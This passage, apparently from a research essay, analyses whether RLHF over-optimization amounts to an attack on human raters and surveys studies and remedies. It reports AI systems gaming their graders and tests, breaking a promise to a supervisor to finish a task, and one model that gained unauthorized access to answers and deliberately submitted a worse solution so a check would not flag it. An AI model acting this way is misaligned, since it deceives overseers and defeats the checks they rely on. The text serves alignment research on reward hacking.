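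This description predicts how the damage depends on the amount of optimization. Quality keeps rising under the regressional mechanism if the noise is well behaved, but it can peak and then fall under the extremal mechanism. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form holds depends on the tail of the error, as in Kwa and colleagues' analysis. The attack description doesn't predict a peak or a fall, because an attack succeeds whenever raters approve of something worse than they think it is.

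Goodhart's law also predicts failures where there are no people to fool, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used a reward model as the labeler. That generality is a weakness here because the law applies to two proxies. The reward model is a proxy for the rater, and the rater's approval is a proxy for true quality. Artifacts come from the first proxy failing and transferred exploits from the second. The law alone gives no reason to expect more artifacts than transferred exploits.

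*The Policy Cliff* (2025) applies this kind of explanation to Wen and colleagues' results. It argues that the reward happened to favor answers that appeal to human biases, and that the policy adopted a persuasive but unsound style because that was the best response to the reward, not because it intended to deceive anyone. The paper adds that a policy can shift to such a style abruptly rather than gradually. Wen and colleagues compared people's judgments only before and after training, so their results can't show which happened. The reward models' inputs also lacked the stories, which may explain the style without any human bias.

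### Adversarial training that raters repair

Greenblatt describes RLHF as a training loop in which the policy finds the reward model's mistakes and raters correct them. If that is right, over-optimization should shrink with each round of labels.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. Over-optimization tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the preferences that served as ground truth. The researchers also varied how each round's policy started, and with some starting points the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimization, which suggests that bad behavior can persist after the reward model that produced it has been replaced.

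Under the attack description, the fresh labels in this loop also make the reward model a better guide to the raters' own mistakes. Both descriptions therefore predict closer agreement with raters after each round. People should also be misled less and less if the repair account is right, whereas the surviving exploits should keep working if the attack description is right. Wolf and colleagues' finding concerns agreement with the labeler, so it supports the repair account only as far as the labeler is right.

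### Improvement with side effects

Most developers would probably describe RLHF more simply, as training that improves a policy but also introduces some unwanted behaviors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says RLHF can improve usefulness and instruction following but also amplify labelers' biases and the reward model's errors.

Unlike the attack description, this one predicts that true quality will usually rise along with approval. It also predicts that unwanted habits can spread even if nobody prefers them, provided they accompany something people do prefer. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) demonstrates this with a policy whose biased answers tended to be better than its other answers. Annotators showed no preference for the bias itself, but reinforcement learning raised the share of biased answers from 19.4% to 100%, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised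 it from 20% to 60%. If biased answers had always outscored the others, best-of-16 would have chosen one about 97% of the time, so the bias spread even though its link with quality was imperfect.

Raters who correctly choose the better answer each time haven't been fooled, so "attack" is a poor description of what happened to them. But if the bias is harmful and raters overlook it, their approval is an error, because a careful judge would mark the answers down.

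Each description fits one version of the reading experiment better. In the original, approval rose but accuracy did not, which is hard to call an improvement. Chandna and colleagues' version with the full stories improved accuracy. Without human judgments of its wrong answers, though, we can't tell whether it also produced a smaller number of successful exploits.

### Whether an attack needs an attacker

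Whether RLHF counts as an attack on raters depends on the definition. If an attack is a search on a copy of a target that finds inputs the target gets wrong, RLHF is one whenever outputs that exploit the reward model also fool raters. Ordinary RLHF is not an attack if the term requires an adversary who intends the error, because developers want good answers and the algorithm only optimizes a score. The forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* takes the second view of adversarial failures, describing an agent that acts "knowing" how the regulator will select. For defense, the search matters more than the intent, because policies can move to other exploits after a repair, as a human attacker would. Developers therefore have good reason to test each repair with a new search.

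### Policies that model their grader

Suppose a policy could distinguish the reward model from the human raters it stands in for, and exploited only the model's quirks. It would produce artifacts wherever exploiting a quirk earned the most reward, and raters would reject them. The premise that exploits fool raters would then be false, and RLHF would be an attack only on the reward model.

Policies can learn at least part of this distinction. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about what reward models prefer, and the models generalized to behave accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which used a related method, describes the result this way. A policy may therefore learn about a quirk from text without first discovering it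 during reinforcement learning. If people don't share the preference described in the text, the policy will produce artifacts.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model sides with its grader against people. They wrote fictional memos, articles and papers in which an automatic code grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotes, while users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The measure is

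$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R_1 - \text{logit}\,R_2, \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where R₁ is how often the style appears when the grader supposedly wants it and users don't, and R₂ is how often it appears in the reverse case. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents had to describe opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models trained to please a different party often inferred that it wanted the same thing. A policy that has learned only which outputs its reward model scores highly might likewise treat those as the outputs people like.

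The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while the way it resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed it to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two rates grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

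This result comes from one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and the grader in the documents scores code automatically. It shows that training can make a model follow its grader when the grader's criteria conflict with what the people in charge want, but it doesn't show that RLHF policies distinguish a reward model from the raters it imitates.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked what models learn before they begin to cheat often. They trained coding models against tests that a program could pass without solving the problem, for instance by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything. At regular intervals, they asked each model about the same solutions. In their main experiment, the model's answers began to separate right solutions from wrong ones at about step 27 and to predict what the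 tests would accept at about step 47. By about step 103, the model could explain how to exploit the difference between correct solutions and accepted ones. Frequent cheating began around step 164.

The model's reasoning about cheating solutions also changed. It described them as correct in 82% of cases at step 40 but in 14% at step 200, when it described them as wrong in 74%. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, cheating shifted to the third, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of it. The policy clearly distinguished correct solutions from accepted ones, but the grader was a test program that didn't rely on human labels.

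OpenAI has also reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded over part of their capabilities training. It calls this reasoning metagaming. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical forum post, quotes passages saying that metagaming does no harm in itself and that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the same period.

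A policy that models its grader would weaken the case for calling RLHF an attack on raters, as long as the reward model has quirks of its own that the policy can exploit for higher reward. As reward models improve, they have fewer such quirks, and earning high reward increasingly means producing what raters would favor, including where the raters are wrong.

The policy might also take people into account directly. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The incident did not involve a reward model trained on raters, but if an attack requires an aim, a policy that adjusts its output to get past a human check comes much closer to one than ordinary RLHF does.

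### Different exploits need different remedies

Developers can choose a remedy without deciding whether to call RLHF an attack on raters, but they need to know whether an exploit of the reward model also fools raters. They can test this by showing the output to ordinary raters and to a careful judge with more time and information. The exploit has transferred to the raters if only the judge rejects the output, and is an artifact of the reward model if the raters reject it too.

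The way to fix artifacts is to improve the reward model. Fresh labels, examples from adversarial searches and more varied ensembles can all help, because people already give the right answer and the model only has to learn it. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a sensible test for such repairs. It trains two policies that differ only in whether they use the original or the edited reward model, then has Claude Sonnet 5 rate the quality of their answers and separately mark needless length, unsupported confidence and sycophancy. The separate marks make it easier to notice a new bad habit when quality improves, but they don't show whether that habit would fool a person.

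For transferred exploits, more labels collected in the same way will mostly repeat the mistake. Raters need more time, the source documents, tools for checking quotations or specialist knowledge. Even a modest change in raters could matter a great deal, as the theory in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* implies. Under an ideal policy with a drift penalty of strength λ, the odds of writing answer 1 instead of answer 2 become

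$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{(r_1-r_2)/\lambda}$$

Suppose two answers are equally good but raters choose the more confident one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41 points. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer over the other by about 58. If better-informed raters chose it 55% of the time, the factor would be about 7. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, and according to the paper, nobody has measured the size of this effect in actual RLHF systems.

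Where informed raters would still be fooled, developers need checks that don't depend on approval, such as known answers, thorough program tests, or verification that a source supports a claim. These checks can have loopholes too, as the flawed tests in Beigi and colleagues' experiment did. Replacing those tests with a complete set cut cheating from 40% of solutions to 6% within 20 training steps, and later to 3%. But the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who stops an exploit with a better check should therefore keep using that check in later training.
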